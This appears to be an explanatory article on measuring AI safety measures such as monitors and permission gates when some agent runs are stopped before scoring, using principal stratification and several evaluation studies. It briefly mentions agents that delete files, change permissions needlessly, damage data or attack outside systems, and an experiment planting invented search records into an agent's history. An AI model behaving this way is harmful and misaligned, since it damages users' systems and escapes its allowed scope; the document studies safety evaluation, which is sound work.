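# Measuring the effect of an AI safety measure when some runs or models are stopped before they can be scored

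## Why comparing only the finished runs misleads

An AI safety measure is something a developer adds to an AI system to make it behave more safely, such as a monitor that watches an agent and can stop it, a permission gate that holds certain actions until a human approves them, or an extra round of training. These measures may reduce how much useful work the system does, and evaluators try to find out by how much. In the usual experiment, the system attempts a set of tasks with and without the measure, and the evaluator compares the scores.

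The comparison gets harder when some attempts end before they can be scored. The agent may crash or run out of time, or the monitor may stop it. If the safety measure changes which attempts finish, the two conditions will have different kinds of finished attempts. Medical statisticians call this problem truncation by death because they ran into it in trials where patients died before their health was due to be measured, but the term now also covers many cases that don't involve death.

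### An invented example

Everything in the following example is invented, and the numbers are round so that each step is easy to check by hand.

An evaluator wants to measure how a monitor affects the performance of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own. The monitor checks each command before it is executed and can send the command back with a warning or stop the agent. The evaluator prepares 2,000 runs, each of which is one attempt by one AI system at one task under fixed settings. They then randomly assign 1,000 runs to proceed without the monitor (arm 0) and 1,000 to proceed with it (arm 1). A run that reaches the end scores 1 if the software passes the task's tests and 0 if it fails.

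Without the monitor, 800 runs finish and 480 of those succeed, or 60%. With the monitor, 600 runs finish and 390 of those succeed, or 65%. The other 200 runs without the monitor and 400 with it have no score.

In this example, the monitor makes the agent worse on the runs that would finish with or without it. But an evaluator who looks only at the finished runs would report that the monitor causes fewer runs to finish and raises the success rate by 5 percentage points. The evaluator could plausibly but wrongly explain the increase by saying that the warnings make the agent more careful, so it writes better code.

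### Potential outcomes and the four strata

Statisticians use potential outcomes to describe what a run would have done in the arm it did not go to. Let S be 1 if a run finishes and 0 if it does not, and let Y be the score of a finished run. For each run, S(1) is whether it would finish with the safety measure, and S(0) is whether it would finish without it. Y(1) and Y(0) are the scores it would get with and without the measure. The effect of the measure on a run's score is Y(1) minus Y(0).

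We can observe only one of the two potential outcomes in that subtraction, because each run goes to only one arm. *Causal Inference* (Ding and Li, 2017) treats this limit as the starting point of the subject, and defines a causal effect as a comparison of potential outcomes for the same set of units under different conditions. The requirement that the units be the same is very important when comparing only the finished runs.

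Writing just one Y(1) and one Y(0) for each run also assumes that the run's result doesn't depend on which arm the other runs are in, and that there is only one version of the measure. Either assumption can fail in an AI experiment. If all the runs share one pool of computing time, a run that the monitor stops early leaves more time for the others. If an engineer adjusts the monitor's threshold halfway through the experiment, runs before and after the change get different versions of the measure. The invented example has neither problem.

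*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses potential outcomes to describe many of the choices that developers of large language models face. A prompt template or routing rule takes the place of the drug, and task success takes the place of the patient's health.

Since S(1) and S(0) can each be 0 or 1, there are four kinds of run. Statisticians call them principal strata.

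| Principal stratum | S(1) | S(0) | Score with the measure, Y(1) | Score without it, Y(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-survivors: finish in both arms | 1 | 1 | exists | exists |
| Finish only without the measure | 0 | 1 | does not exist | exists |
| Finish only with the measure | 1 | 0 | exists | does not exist |
| Never finish | 0 | 0 | does not exist | does not exist |

Only the always-survivors, the runs that would finish with or without the monitor, have two scores whose difference gives the monitor's effect. If the monitor would stop a run, that run's score under monitoring, Y(1), is undefined, not just unrecorded.

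Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, explains why patients should be grouped by both whether they would survive with the treatment and whether they would survive without it. Actual survival generally depends on the treatment, so the treatment partly determines who is in a group of actual survivors. The pair of potential outcomes does not depend on which treatment the patient gets, and assignment only determines which of the two is observed. Likewise, a run belongs to its stratum before the evaluator assigns it to an arm, and the assignment cannot change that.

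In the clinical literature, *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* uses blunter labels, calling people "protected" if they survive only with treatment and "harmed" if they survive only without it. Those words fit a drug better than a safety measure. A monitor may stop a run that it was designed to stop, and calling that run "harmed" would presume that stopping it was bad, which the evaluation should leave open.

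### What lies behind the example's numbers

The strata can't be observed directly in a real experiment, but we can specify them in this invented example. Suppose 60% of runs are always-survivors, 20% would finish only without the monitor, and 20% would not finish in either arm, perhaps because their tasks exhaust the time limit whatever the agent does. No runs would finish only with the monitor.

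Without the monitor, always-survivors succeed 70% of the time, while the runs that the monitor would stop succeed only 30% of the time. This gap is plausible because a struggling agent tries odder commands, deletes things, and changes permissions unnecessarily, which makes the monitor more likely to stop the run. With the monitor, the success rate of always-survivors falls to 65% because the agent uses some of its limited time to rewrite commands that came back with a warning.

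The next table sets out what happens to 1,000 runs in each arm.

| Principal stratum | Runs | Finish without | Succeed without | Finish with | Succeed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-survivors | 600 | 600 | 420 (70%) | 600 | 390 (65%) |
| Finish only without the measure | 200 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 0 | no score |
| Finish only with the measure | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | none |
| Never finish | 200 | 0 | no score | 0 | no score |
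| All runs | 1,000 | 800 | 480 (60%) | 600 | 390 (65%) |

The evaluator sees only the bottom row. The effect on always-survivors is in the top row, and it is 65% minus 70%, or minus 5 percentage points. Among 600 runs that would finish either way, the monitor loses 30 successes. The comparison of finishers has the right size and the wrong sign. (The matching size is an accident of the numbers.)

The 60% in arm 0 is an average over two sorts of run. Three quarters of the finishers there are always-survivors, at 70%, and one quarter are runs that the monitor would have stopped, at 30%. In arm 1 the second sort has gone, and the finishers are always-survivors only. When no run finishes only thanks to the measure, the difference between finishers therefore splits into two parts:

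difference between finishers = effect on always-survivors + (share of arm 0 finishers that the measure would stop) × (their shortfall against always-survivors in arm 0)

In percentage points, the example gives 5 = −5 + ¼ × (70 − 30). The second part, 10 points, comes from removing weak runs from the average and doesn't reflect how well the agent works under the monitor. A school can raise its mean exam mark the same way by keeping its weakest pupils out of the exam.

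The same formula covers other cases. If the monitor's warnings had no effect on the always-survivors, so that they succeeded 70% of the time in both arms, comparing the finishers would still show a gain of 10 points. Now suppose the monitor tended to stop runs that cut corners and would have passed the tests 90% of the time, with the rest of the original example unchanged. Arm 0 finishers would then succeed 75% of the time, and the comparison would show a loss of 10 points where the true loss is 5. The bias can therefore make a safety measure look better or worse than it is, depending on which runs the measure removes, so an evaluator can't tell the direction of the error just from knowing that the monitor stops many runs.

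The evaluator can't determine the effect on always-survivors from their own data either. The 480 successes in arm 0 could also arise if always-survivors and the runs that the monitor would stop both succeeded 60% of the time without the monitor, with 360 successes from the first group and 120 from the second. Every count in the bottom row would be the same, but the effect on always-survivors would be plus 5 instead of the minus 5 assumed in this example.

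### Why random assignment does not prevent this

Random assignment is the standard way to avoid comparing unlike groups, and it worked here. Each arm began with 600 always-survivors, 200 runs that only the monitor would stop and 200 that would never finish. (In a real experiment the numbers would match only approximately, and more closely with more runs.) If every run in both arms had produced a score, the difference between the two averages would have been a fair estimate of the monitor's average effect.

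The two arms become different after assignment, because the monitor affects which runs finish. Once the evaluator sets aside the runs without a score, the arm without the monitor has lost its hopeless runs, and the arm with the monitor has lost its struggling runs as well.

A more familiar error can arise with the router that Frauen and colleagues describe, a program that passes each user's query to one of several language models. If the router sends the harder queries to the larger model, that model will look worse in the logs than it is. Assigning queries to models at random fixes this error, but random assignment doesn't fix the problem with the monitor, because the monitor separates hard runs from easy ones inside arm 1, while the experiment is under way.

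*Identification and estimation of survivor average causal effects* (Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) describes the general mechanism using a study of smoking and mental decline in old age. Smoking affects who lives to the last follow-up visit, and so do other health problems, which also affect mental decline. A smoker who is alive at that visit survived despite smoking, which suggests that the person had other advantages. Among survivors, smoking therefore becomes linked to the other causes of death, even if they were unrelated at the start, and it can appear to change mental decline when it has no effect. This is called collider bias because two causes meet, or collide, in the variable used to select the sample. In the monitor example, the two causes are the monitor and the difficulty of the task, and both affect whether a run finishes. A run that finishes while monitored was probably on one of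 the easier tasks.

Comparing only finished runs that look alike, for instance runs with the same number of error messages, may not remove the bias. Tchetgen Tchetgen shows that, in a study of smoking, adjusting for a health measure from an intermediate visit does not remove the bias if smoking has already affected that measure and the measure shares unrecorded causes with the final outcome. Adjusting for error messages raises the same problem, because the monitor changes how many there are and task difficulty affects both the messages and the final score.

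Comparing finished runs within groups fixed in advance is safer, but the result can still be biased. Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki (2026), in *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework*, work through an imagined trial in which the outcome is a patient's quality of life after one year, and age affects both survival and quality of life. They classify every possible type of patient by which combinations of treatment, age and other background factors would keep the patient alive. Even within a single age band, some types survive only with treatment, so they count towards the treated group's average but never the untreated group's. The equivalent for the monitor is comparing finished runs on easy tasks only, or on hard tasks only. Within each difficulty band, some runs may still finish in one arm but not the other, and the comparison is biased if their chance of success differs from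 that of runs that would finish in both arms.

More data will not help either. With 1,000 runs in each arm, the standard error of the difference between finishers (how far chance alone would typically move it) is about 2.6 percentage points, so a cautious evaluator might doubt a gain of 5 points. With 100,000 runs in each arm, the standard error would be about 0.26 points and the gain would look certain, even though the monitor did not produce it for any fixed set of runs.

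### The survivor average causal effect

The quantity that the example has been calling the effect on always-survivors has a standard name, the survivor average causal effect, or SACE. Written out, it is

SACE = E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | S(1) = 1, S(0) = 1 ]

where E stands for the average and the part after the bar says over which runs to take it. In the example the SACE is minus 5 percentage points. It is a causal effect in the sense that Ding and Li require, because both scores in the subtraction belong to the same runs. The difference between finishers fails that test: its first half averages over 600 runs' worth of always-survivors and its second half over those plus 200 others.

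Evaluators generally can't identify the always-survivors, because they would need to know both S(1) and S(0) for the same run. Gonçalves and colleagues describe this group as "not discernible without strong assumptions". The example is easier than most because no run in it finishes only with the monitor. Every run that finishes with the monitor must therefore be an always-survivor, and every run that fails to finish without it must be one that never finishes. But an evaluator would have to assume that no run finishes only with the monitor, which is a form of monotonicity. Even then, the data would not show which finishers in arm 0 are always-survivors and which finish only without the monitor.

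Which group a patient or run belongs to also depends on circumstances. In Gonçalves and colleagues' model, some patients would survive with or without treatment if they were under 60, and would die with or without it if they were older. A coding agent could likewise finish short tasks in both arms and long tasks in neither. Gonçalves and colleagues write the SACE as an average of the effects at each level of the background feature, weighted by how common each level is among always-survivors rather than in the whole population. If the monitor slows the agent down and so does more damage on long tasks, but few long tasks finish, the SACE will mostly reflect the effect on short tasks. Two evaluators with different mixes of tasks could therefore both be correct and still report different SACEs for the same agent and monitor.

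The SACE covers only 600 of every 1,000 runs in the example. An evaluator still has to decide whether it is the right effect to estimate, and other effects could be estimated instead.

### Where the method came from

Robins, Rotnitzky and Vansteelandt, in *Discussion of "Principal stratification designs"*, trace the idea, which is older than its name, to a 1986 paper by Robins on mortality studies. A researcher who wants to know whether an exposure leads to death from one disease cannot observe that outcome in people who first die of something else, and the exposure may also affect those other deaths. Robins proposed comparing only people who would not die of the competing causes, whatever their exposure. Several statisticians adopted the same comparison over the next two decades.

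*Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (Frangakis and Rubin, 2002) turned the practice of sorting patients by their potential outcomes into a general framework and gave it the name still used today. The paper argued that many scientific questions require adjusting for something that happens after treatment begins, and that the standard adjustments estimate quantities that are not causal effects. Survival is one such event. Another is whether a patient takes the assigned drug, and in the 1990s statisticians were already sorting patients by whether they would take it under each assignment.

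Rubin came to the problem of death through a drug trial in the early 1990s, when he was a consultant to Amgen. The company had a product for ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles and usually kills when the lungs can no longer work. The main outcome was how much air a patient could blow out two years after joining the trial, but many patients died before then. Rubin recalls that the project was trying to handle the absent measurements with methods for missing data, and he objected that a dead patient has no lung capacity that could be missing. He points to the same structure in schooling, where pupils who drop out have no final test score, and in job training, where people without a job have no wage.

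His own example is as artificial as the monitor example, and deliberately extreme. In it, 20% of patients survive with or without the drug, and the drug raises their quality of life from 700 to 900 on an imaginary scale. Another 40% survive only with the drug, with a poor quality of life of 600. A further 20% survive only without it, at 800, and the remaining 20% die either way. The drug raises survival from 40% to 60%, and it improves quality of life by 200 points for patients who would survive either way. Yet the survivors who took it average 700, because two thirds of them are the frail patients it kept alive, and the survivors who did not take it average 750. Anyone comparing only survivors would conclude that the drug lowers quality of life by 50 points.

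The drug looks worse than it is because it keeps weak patients in the average, whereas the measure in the monitor example looked better than it was because it removed weak runs. Some AI safety measures could look worse than they are for the same reason as the drug. For example, a permission gate that keeps an agent from wrecking its own working files would let some hard runs finish that would otherwise have collapsed, and that alone might lower the success rate among finished runs.

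Rubin also considers a case in which the four groups are equally large. Comparing survivors misleads here even though the drug has no effect on the survival rate. Half the patients in each arm survive, because the drug saves some patients and kills just as many others. Survivors with the drug average 750 (half at 900, half at 600), and survivors without it also average 750 (half at 700, half at 800). The comparison therefore shows no effect, although always-survivors still gain 200 points from the drug.

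Comparing only the survivors is safe if the treatment changes nobody's survival. Tchetgen Tchetgen shows that the survivors in each arm are then a random sample of the always-survivors, so the simple difference equals the SACE. Researchers sometimes have reason to believe something close to this. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* discusses a survivors-only analysis of SCORAD, a clinical trial whose treatments did not aim to prolong life and whose arms showed no statistically significant difference in survival. The paper notes that the analysis would have been biased if one treatment had kept frail patients alive for longer. The purpose of the treatments is the stronger reason to trust the analysis, because equal survival rates can hide opposite effects on individuals that cancel out. An evaluator of a monitor cannot use that reason, because stopping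 runs is one of the monitor's purposes.

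## Recording how each run ended and whether it has a score

If evaluators can't assume that the safety measure has no effect on whether runs finish, they have to measure that effect. To do this, they need a table with one row for every scheduled run, including runs that produced nothing. It is best to create the rows before the experiment starts, because a run that never began leaves no log file, and an analyst who builds the table from log files afterwards won't notice that the run is missing.

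Each row starts with the task, the arm, the exact model and settings, and a difficulty label that the evaluator chose before assigning the run. After the run, the evaluator adds how it ended, what ended it, whether it left a submission, and how much time and context it used. (Context is the text a language model can take in at once, and a long run can fill it up.) The last entries are the finish indicator S and R, which is 1 if the evaluator has a score on record and 0 otherwise.

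Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, recorded how each trial ended in experiments on how misleading starting conditions affect agents that search for documents. Of the 41,400 trials they submitted, 64 ended in an error, 388 came back empty, and 40,948 gave an answer that they could grade. They recorded trials that never ran separately. One experiment planted invented records of earlier searches in the agent's history. The safety layer of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, blocks such records, so that model has no trials in those conditions. The skipped trials are not among the 452 failures, so someone who counted only failures would miss the safety layer's largest effect on what could be scored.

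### Undefined, missing and censored scores

A run can lack a score for several reasons. The score is undefined if there is nothing for it to measure, as in truncation by death. It is missing if the run produced something that could be scored but nobody recorded the score, for example because the grading program failed. A quantity is censored if the evaluator knows only that it lies beyond the point where observation stopped. For example, when a 20-minute limit ends a run, the evaluator knows only that the agent would have needed more than 20 minutes.

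Undefined and missing scores often occur in the same study. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Inference with Outcomes Truncated by Death and Missing Not at Random*, analyse a trial of HIV drugs in which the outcome was whether a patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, had risen after 96 weeks. Some patients died before then and had no count. Others were alive but in poor health and missed the follow-up, so they had a count that could have been measured but wasn't. Li and colleagues give each patient one indicator, S, for survival and another, R, for whether a survivor's count is recorded. The pair (S, R) is (0, 0) for a patient who died, (1, 0) for a survivor whose count is missing, and (1, 1) for a survivor whose count is recorded.

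The same mixture arises when the monitor stops one run and the grader crashes on the output of another run that finished. If an analyst treats the two alike and fills in an estimated score for both, the stopped run gets a result it never had. Dropping both discards a score that the evaluator could still get for the finished run. It also redefines the always-survivors as the runs that would finish and be graded successfully in both arms, a group that depends on the grader as well as the agent.

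Missing scores can also bias a comparison. Li and colleagues assume that, among survivors with the same background features and the same outcome, the treatment does not affect whether the outcome is recorded. This assumption is reasonable for patients who stay at home because they feel ill. It could easily fail for a monitor, since warnings make transcripts longer and a language model grader may fail more often on long transcripts. Unlike doctors, evaluators can store the output and grade it again. Xiao and Yu found that their graders had seen only the first 2,000 characters of some answers. When they regraded the 342 affected answers in their main dataset using the full text, 35 grades changed.

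### What each ending does to the score

Whether a run that ends early has a defined score depends on what the evaluator chose to measure. Suppose a run uses up its time before submitting an answer. If the outcome is "task done within the budget", the run scores 0. If the outcome is "quality of the submitted answer", the score is undefined because there is no answer to assess.

| Ending | Task done within the budget | Quality of the submitted answer | Can the evaluator still get the score? |
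|---|---|---|---|
| Normal submission | yes or no | exists | yes, by grading the stored answer |
| Stop by the safety measure | no | undefined | no |
| Refusal | no, unless declining was the task | undefined, unless the rubric covers refusals | no |
| Time or context exhausted | no | undefined | only under a larger budget |
| Crash that the agent caused | no | undefined | no |
| Crash of the test equipment | missing | missing | yes, by a rerun |
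| Provider error | missing | missing | yes, by a rerun |
| Withdrawal for reasons unrelated to the run | missing | missing | yes, while the model is available |
| Withdrawal because of what the agent did | no | undefined | no |

If an evaluator switches the monitor off after it stops a run and lets the agent continue so that the run can be scored, the resulting score represents neither arm, because the agent worked under the monitor's warnings before the stop and without them afterwards.

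Refusals are hard to classify because a refusal is a kind of answer. One of Xiao and Yu's experiments tested whether agents adopt a wrong answer more often when a misleading document comes first in the search results. Some agents read the conflicting documents and declined to pick either answer. GLM-5, a model from Z.AI, did so in 89% of its trials. Xiao and Yu count these refusals as usable trials and score them 0, because the agent did not adopt the wrong answer. If they had measured the share of wrong answers only among trials where the agent chose one, the refusals would have had no score, and changing the order of the documents could have changed which trials counted.

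When a run crashes, the evaluator has to find the cause. If the agent filled its own disk, the crash should count as a failure at the task, but a crash caused by a power cut in the data centre should not. Provider errors usually shouldn't count either, but the monitor can cause some of them. If it sends every command to a second model, it doubles the number of calls, and the monitored arm may hit the provider's rate limit more often. Those extra errors are an effect of the monitor as the evaluator deployed it, and whether to include them depends on whether users would face the same limit.

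Evaluators also stop runs for different reasons. If money runs out and the evaluator cancels the last hundred runs on a randomly ordered list, their scores are simply missing. If the evaluator stops agents that start attacking outside systems, the evaluator is acting as a second safety measure, and probably does so more often in the arm without the monitor. A separate section covers the retirement of a whole model, which makes reruns impossible.

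Rerunning a lost run produces a new attempt, which can differ a good deal from the one it replaces. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, repeated each configuration of a coding agent five times and found that about 54% of the variation in scores among genuine attempts came from repetition alone. A new attempt is still a fair replacement if the fault was unrelated to how the run was going. But a fault that is equally likely in every minute hits a two-hour run far more often than a five-minute one, so if the evaluator keeps rerunning until something finishes, short attempts will be over-represented among the replacements. The safest policy is to set a limit on reruns in advance, apply it to both arms, and keep the original row in the ledger next to the new one.

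### Two ways of treating runs that hit a limit

Two evaluations from 2026 show how much the choice of outcome matters. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the same 178 requests that users had sent to a scientific agent, for a total of 1,602 runs. Three language models then judged the results on a scale from 0 to 10. They were told to score whatever work existed when a run was cut off, without guessing what might have followed. Every run therefore has a score, and the outcome is roughly what the user got.

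Of the 1,602 runs, 224 hit the model's context limit, 14 ended in an error, 10 ended in the middle of a tool call, and 1,354 stopped cleanly. Brueckner and colleagues classify 258 runs (16.1%) as truncated. These averaged 2.18, against 6.73 for the rest, and none was rated fully successful by a majority of the judges. A ledger should keep the raw ending code separate from the evaluator's classification, because the two can differ. Only 248 runs ended in something other than a clean stop, so at least ten of the truncated runs must have the code for a clean stop.

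Truncation was heavily concentrated in two models. It ended 64.6% of the runs by NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and 52.8% of those by Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, about 209 of the 258 truncated runs. Two other models had no truncated runs. Brueckner and colleagues therefore argue against filtering out truncated runs, because that would raise the scores of the weakest systems. Muse Spark, for example, averaged 4.27 over all its runs. As a rough estimate, if its truncated runs scored 2.18, the average for truncated runs in general, its other runs averaged about 6.6. Filtering would then lift it past Gemini 3.6 Flash, which finished every run and averaged 5.84.

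In the K-Bench data, whether a run was truncated at the context limit seems to depend on the model's behaviour and not only on the size of its context window. Muse Spark and Gemini 3.6 Flash both had windows of about a million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), but Muse Spark truncated on 52.8% of its runs and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 0%. Gemma 4, which had the smallest window, truncated less often than Grok 4.5, whose window was nearly twice as large. Muse Spark often repeated nearly identical failing commands and seems to have used up its window that way. This supports scoring truncation as the model's own failure. The case is weaker for the 14 runs that ended in an error, all of which scored 0. If the provider caused any of those errors, the zero penalizes the model for something it did not do.

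Brueckner and colleagues, by contrast, drew 200 requests and dropped the 22 that at least one of the nine models refused, so that every model would face the same tasks. They acknowledge that the benchmark therefore provides no information about requests near a vendor's safety boundary. That limitation is acceptable in a general comparison of models. But in a test of a training change that makes a model refuse more, the same rule would discard the tasks on which the change had an effect.

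In experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues, agents had to find a published scientific model and use it to solve one of four tasks from astronomy and genomics. A run counts as complete only if the agent submits an answer before its time is up, and incomplete runs get no score. (In K-Bench, by contrast, all 1,602 runs count as "completed", including the truncated ones.) Of the 8,640 runs in their main experiments, 19.3% ran out of time. The share was 4.7% on a set of multiple-choice questions about astronomy and 38.3% on predicting how RNA molecules fold.

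The experiment also varied the time budget, giving each agent 5, 10 or 20 minutes, and this changed which runs had a score. Wiedmann and colleagues compute scores over completed runs only. The score is the share of the gap closed between the language model working alone (0) and the specialist scientific model (1). For their smallest model, going from 5 to 20 minutes lowered the score by 0.067 (95% confidence interval 0.039 to 0.093). Extra time may have hurt if agents used it to pursue a bad approach further. But the same fall would appear if weak runs that used to time out now submitted something, just as the drug in Rubin's example lowered the survivors' average by keeping frail patients alive.

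They check for this by comparing only configurations that completed at least one run under every budget. The fall shrinks to 0.045. When they require at least three completed runs out of five under every budget, it disappears, with averages of 0.81 at 5 minutes and 0.82 at 20. They conclude that part of the fall is a selection effect. Even the stricter check doesn't show how large that part is, because a configuration may still have three completed runs at 5 minutes and five at 20. The check also leaves out the configurations that finish least often, and extra time could affect those differently.

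Similar caution applies to their main result, that the information given to the agent matters more than the size of the model or the time allowed. When they repeatedly resampled runs from their data, information ranked first in at least 99% of the samples, which is good evidence that the result isn't a fluke. But runs that did not complete stayed incomplete in every sample, so any bias from looking only at completed runs would be there each time. The large effect of information, rather than the resampling, is the reason to think the finding is probably right.

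Wiedmann and colleagues also kept each agent's final working folder, so under a rule like the one in K-Bench, any unfinished run that had already written a draft answer might have received a score. The unfinished runs lacked scores partly because of a decision about what to measure. The next section covers how to make that decision, including the option of counting every early ending as a failure.

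Their limits were in minutes of clock time. The models' text generation speed varied from run to run, and running code took up more than half the time for every model. A run on a busy server can therefore time out when the same run on an idle one would have finished. Recording the generation speed next to each time-out in the ledger helps the evaluator tell whether the agent or the machine was slow.

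### Losses that differ between conditions

Another of Xiao and Yu's experiments tested whether an agent becomes less accurate when the user suggests a wrong answer and asks the agent to check it. Claude Fable 5 often returned an empty response, and the rate varied by condition. Out of 200 trials per condition, it gave a usable answer in 137 with no suggestion, 169 with a wrong suggestion, 160 with a correct one, and 194 when it had to state its own first guess.

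The suggestion therefore changed which trials had an answer to grade. Xiao and Yu note that the empty responses may be related to the model's tendency to hedge, and that the resulting error could go in either direction. They make no claim about Fable 5 in this experiment, but they report results for the other nine models because none of these lost more than two trials in either of the conditions compared. Excluding only Fable 5 seems right, because with 63 answers missing from one condition and 31 from the other, its remaining answers could support almost any conclusion.

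"Empty response" is also a poor category for a ledger, because a response can be empty when a safety filter blocks it, the provider has a fault, or the model uses up its token allowance before writing anything. An evaluator who records only "empty" can't separate these cases later. The difference matters because a rerun could supply the score missing after a provider fault, whereas the quality of an answer blocked by a filter is undefined.

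### A first table of endings

Once the ledger is complete, the first thing to compute is a table of how runs ended, by arm and task difficulty. In the invented example, suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and runs end early only when the monitor stops them or they time out.

| Tasks | Arm | Runs | Finished | Stopped by the monitor | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Without the monitor | 500 | 460 (92%) | 0 | 40 |
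| Easy | With the monitor | 500 | 420 (84%) | 50 | 30 |
| Hard | Without the monitor | 500 | 340 (68%) | 0 | 160 |
| Hard | With the monitor | 500 | 180 (36%) | 210 | 110 |
| All | Without the monitor | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 0 | 200 |
| All | With the monitor | 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 260 | 140 |

The difficulty label has to come from something the monitor can't affect. In K-Bench, longer requests and more attached files both went with lower scores. The share of runs that a majority of judges called fully successful fell from 50.7% with no attachments to 23.5% with four or more. An evaluator knows both the request length and the number of attachments before a run begins. The number of commands the agent used would be a bad label, because the monitor's warnings change it.

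Unlike the score, S has a value for every run, so the evaluator can compare finishing between the full randomised arms without the problems described so far. The monitor lowers the share of runs that finish by 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2, which chance can't plausibly explain. The drop is 8 points on easy tasks and 32 on hard ones. The two groups of finished runs therefore differ, with easy tasks making up 57.5% of them without the monitor and 70% with it.

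The columns for separate endings need more careful reading. In the example, time-outs fall from 200 to 140 under the monitor because it stops 60 runs that would have run out of time, not because it makes the agent faster. Those 60 are among the 260 runs the monitor stops, so it kept only 200 runs from finishing.

An imbalance like this one shows that the measure changes which runs finish. It doesn't show whether comparing only the finished runs makes the measure look better or worse than it is, or whether the monitor was right to stop the runs it did.

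A balanced table can hide an effect of the safety measure on which runs finish. A small table may look balanced only because it has too few runs to show a difference. If about 80% of runs finish and each cell has 50 runs per arm, the standard error of the difference is 8 points, so a real 10-point drop could easily be missed. Even in a large table, the runs that the measure rescues can cancel out the runs that it stops, as in Rubin's case of four equal groups.

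Fable 5's results in the document-order experiment are a real example of nearly equal losses. Out of 200 questions in each condition, the model returned 40 empty responses when the misleading document came first and 34 when the correct one did. On the 135 questions answered in both conditions, it adopted wrong answers 9.6 points more often when the misleading document came first. The 74 empty responses fell on 65 different questions, so only 9 questions lost both answers, and about three quarters of the questions lost in each condition had an answer in the other. Under the least favourable assumption about the missing answers, the effect would have been minus 8.5 points, and Xiao and Yu draw no conclusion about its direction.

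## Deciding which effect to estimate

Once evaluators know how each run ended, they have to decide how to count each kind of ending. In the invented example, if every unfinished run counts as a failure, the monitor lowers the success rate by 9 percentage points, from 48% of all runs to 39%. Among always-survivors, it lowers the rate by 5 points. Among finished runs, the rate rises by 5 points. These results come from the same agent, monitor and runs, and they differ only because each uses a different estimand, the exact quantity that the evaluator sets out to estimate.

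Drug regulators faced this problem long before AI evaluators did. In 2019, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators agree on common technical requirements, published *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*. The guideline, which statisticians usually call E9(R1), gives researchers a vocabulary for choosing which effect to estimate. ICH recommends that researchers first fix the estimand, meaning the effect they want to estimate, then choose a method that estimates it, and then check how far the result depends on the method's assumptions. If evaluators start with the method instead, the estimand may be determined by how their software handles missing scores. For example, an evaluator whose script drops every row without a score is comparing only finished runs, perhaps without noticing.

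Much of the guideline is about intercurrent events, such as a stop by the monitor, which happen after treatment begins and affect what a measurement means or whether it exists. These events also happen in ordinary use, so ICH doesn't regard them as flaws in the data. It lists several strategies for dealing with them, and researchers can use different strategies for different events in the same study.

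Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) argue in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* that researchers should start by writing down exactly what each arm does, rather than by listing intercurrent events. If a diabetes trial's protocol tells patients to stop taking a drug when it causes serious side effects, a patient who stops for that reason is following the protocol, while one who stops because he dislikes his doctor is deviating from it.

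Their advice applies well to AI evaluations. The monitor's stops are part of the safety measure under test, whereas an engineer who switches the monitor off during a busy hour departs from it. The description of the measure should also cover what follows a stop, because a stop does much less harm if a person takes over the task than if the user gets nothing.

### Scoring the final result whatever happened

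The simplest strategy, which ICH calls the treatment policy strategy, is to ignore the event and use the final score. This estimates the total effect of switching the measure on, including the effects of everything that follows from it.

When human reviewers at a permission gate correct a command, the run's final score partly reflects their work. If the same reviewers will be there in deployment, their help is part of what the gate provides, and the evaluator should score the result as it stands. This strategy also fits the monitor's warnings, since a run that finishes after three warnings has an ordinary score.

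The strategy fails for stopped runs because they have no later value to score. ICH notes that researchers generally can't use it for events such as death, for the same reason. The evaluator can sometimes get around this by following tasks rather than runs. If users will restart the agent after a stop, the evaluator can do the same in the experiment and score whatever software each task has produced by a fixed deadline. This measures the combined effect of the monitor and the restarts, which may be closer to what a company wants to know.

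### Counting an early ending as a failure

ICH's composite strategy treats an event such as early stopping as part of the outcome. If the outcome is success or failure and a patient stops a drug because it is toxic, stopping counts as "another mode of failure". An evaluator using this strategy estimates how much successful work we get from everything we start.

In the example, 390 of 1,000 runs succeed with the monitor and 480 of 1,000 without it, so the effect is minus 9 points. This estimate needs no assumption about who the always-survivors are. It compares the full randomised arms, and every run has a value. When no run finishes only thanks to the measure, the effect splits into two losses:

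effect on all runs = (share of always-survivors × SACE) − (share that only the measure keeps from finishing × their success rate without it)

In percentage points, that is −9 = 0.6 × (−5) − 0.2 × 30. Of the 90 successes lost per 1,000 runs, 30 are lost because always-survivors do worse under the monitor, and 60 because the monitor stops runs that would have succeeded. The evaluator observes the total but not how much of it comes from each cause.

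Scoring an unfinished run as 0 is a judgement that it is worth the same as a failed run. A stop may be better than finished software that fails its tests, because the user learns at once that the job isn't done. Suppose every unfinished run in either arm is worth v, on a scale where a failed run is worth 0 and a successful one is worth 1. The effect in percentage points is then −9 + 20v, because the monitored arm has 200 more unfinished runs. The loss disappears at v = 0.45. If runs that end early tend to leave a database half changed, v may be negative, and at v = −0.5 the loss grows to 19 points. Evaluators should choose v before they see the results, and show how the conclusion depends on it.

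The size of a composite effect also depends on how many tasks in the test set the agent can never finish. If the evaluator added 1,000 runs per arm on such tasks, the success rates would be 19.5% and 24%, and the loss would halve to 4.5 points. The SACE would stay at minus 5. A developer could exploit this to make a safety measure appear to reduce the success rate only slightly, so the test tasks should resemble those the agent will be given in use.

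In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) applied a composite rule to a guardrail, a second model that checks each action of a computer-using agent before the agent carries it out. Under this rule, a run succeeds only if the agent does the task and damages nothing it should preserve. They started from 40 tasks the agent could already complete and made 45 versions in which a careless shortcut would do damage. One task is to clear the user's YouTube history, and they added entries from other sites that the agent should leave alone.

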